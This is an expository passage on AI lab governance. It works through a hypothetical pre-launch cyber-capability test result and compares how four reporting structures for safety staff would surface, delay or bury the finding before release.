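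Suppose that ten days before a lab is due to launch a new model, a tester gives the model better tools and more time, and it breaks into a well-defended practice network in four of ten attempts. It had never succeeded before. The lab's published policy requires extra safeguards before a model with this ability is released, and building them would take about six weeks. The sales team has already told customers the launch date.

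What happens next depends partly on where the lab has put its safety staff:

| Safety reports to | Who learns of the result | Who can hold the release | Who can overrule | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The research chief | The research chief, probably the same day | The research chief | The chief executive | Test logs, and a report the research chief has approved |
| The general counsel | The general counsel, then the chief executive | The chief executive, on legal advice | The chief executive can reject the advice | Test logs, and a memo that may be privileged |
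| The heads of several teams | The cyber specialist's manager | Each head, for their own product | The chief executive, if anyone tells them | Messages scattered among the teams |
| An officer whom only the board can remove | The officer, then the board | The board, or the officer if the policy allows it | The board | A written warning and board minutes |

The research chief can respond fastest. The testers could repeat the experiment overnight, and the researchers who trained the model could start on a fix the next morning. But the research chief is also responsible for delivering the model on time, and can avoid acting on the result without openly rejecting it, for example by asking for another test. If the model succeeds in only two of the next ten attempts, the report might describe the evidence as inconclusive, and the chief executive might never learn of the disagreement.

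A general counsel would ask whether the release breaks the lab's policy. Under California's law, a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so the lawyer may have a strong argument for waiting, the kind that worked for the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. But if the policy covers models that can "reliably" break into such networks, a lawyer could conclude that four successes in ten don't count. Privilege protects communications with lawyers rather than the underlying facts, so a regulator could probably still get the test logs. The recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it might stay secret.

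If specialists are spread across teams, the cyber expert might work beside the engineers who can build the safeguards, which might cut the six weeks to four. Suppose the expert reports to the head of the lab's coding product, who agrees to delay that product. The same model runs the lab's chatbot, and the head of the chatbot product may not have heard about the test. That week, a biology specialist on another team gets a result just below a different threshold. Each result might look manageable alone, and nobody is responsible for considering them together.

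An officer whom only the board can remove is the most likely to get the warning to someone who can overrule the chief executive. But the officer first has to hear about it, and may not if the testers work for the research chief. If the officer has only the powers that Article 41 gives a platform's head of compliance, the board also has to meet and decide within ten days. The chief executive will probably tell the board's members that the test was unrealistic, and they may not know enough to judge.

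Professional registration gives some safety officers another source of independence. Britain's health service requires the makers of health software and the organizations that deploy it to name a Clinical Safety Officer, who is accountable for the system's safety documentation, as *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) describes. The officer must be a senior clinician with a current registration, and so has professional standing to protect as well as a job. AI testers have no comparable license, so a lab's safety officer would depend more on the board's protection.

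In all four structures, a chief executive who knows about the test result and wants to delay the launch can do so. The differences matter when the chief executive wants to launch or hasn't heard about the result. They also matter when nobody makes a decision, because by default the model is released on the announced date even if people are still arguing about the test. The lab could reverse that default by requiring a named person to sign a decision on every threshold result before release. This would be a heavy burden for a platform that changes its products every day, but a small one for a lab that releases a few major models a year.
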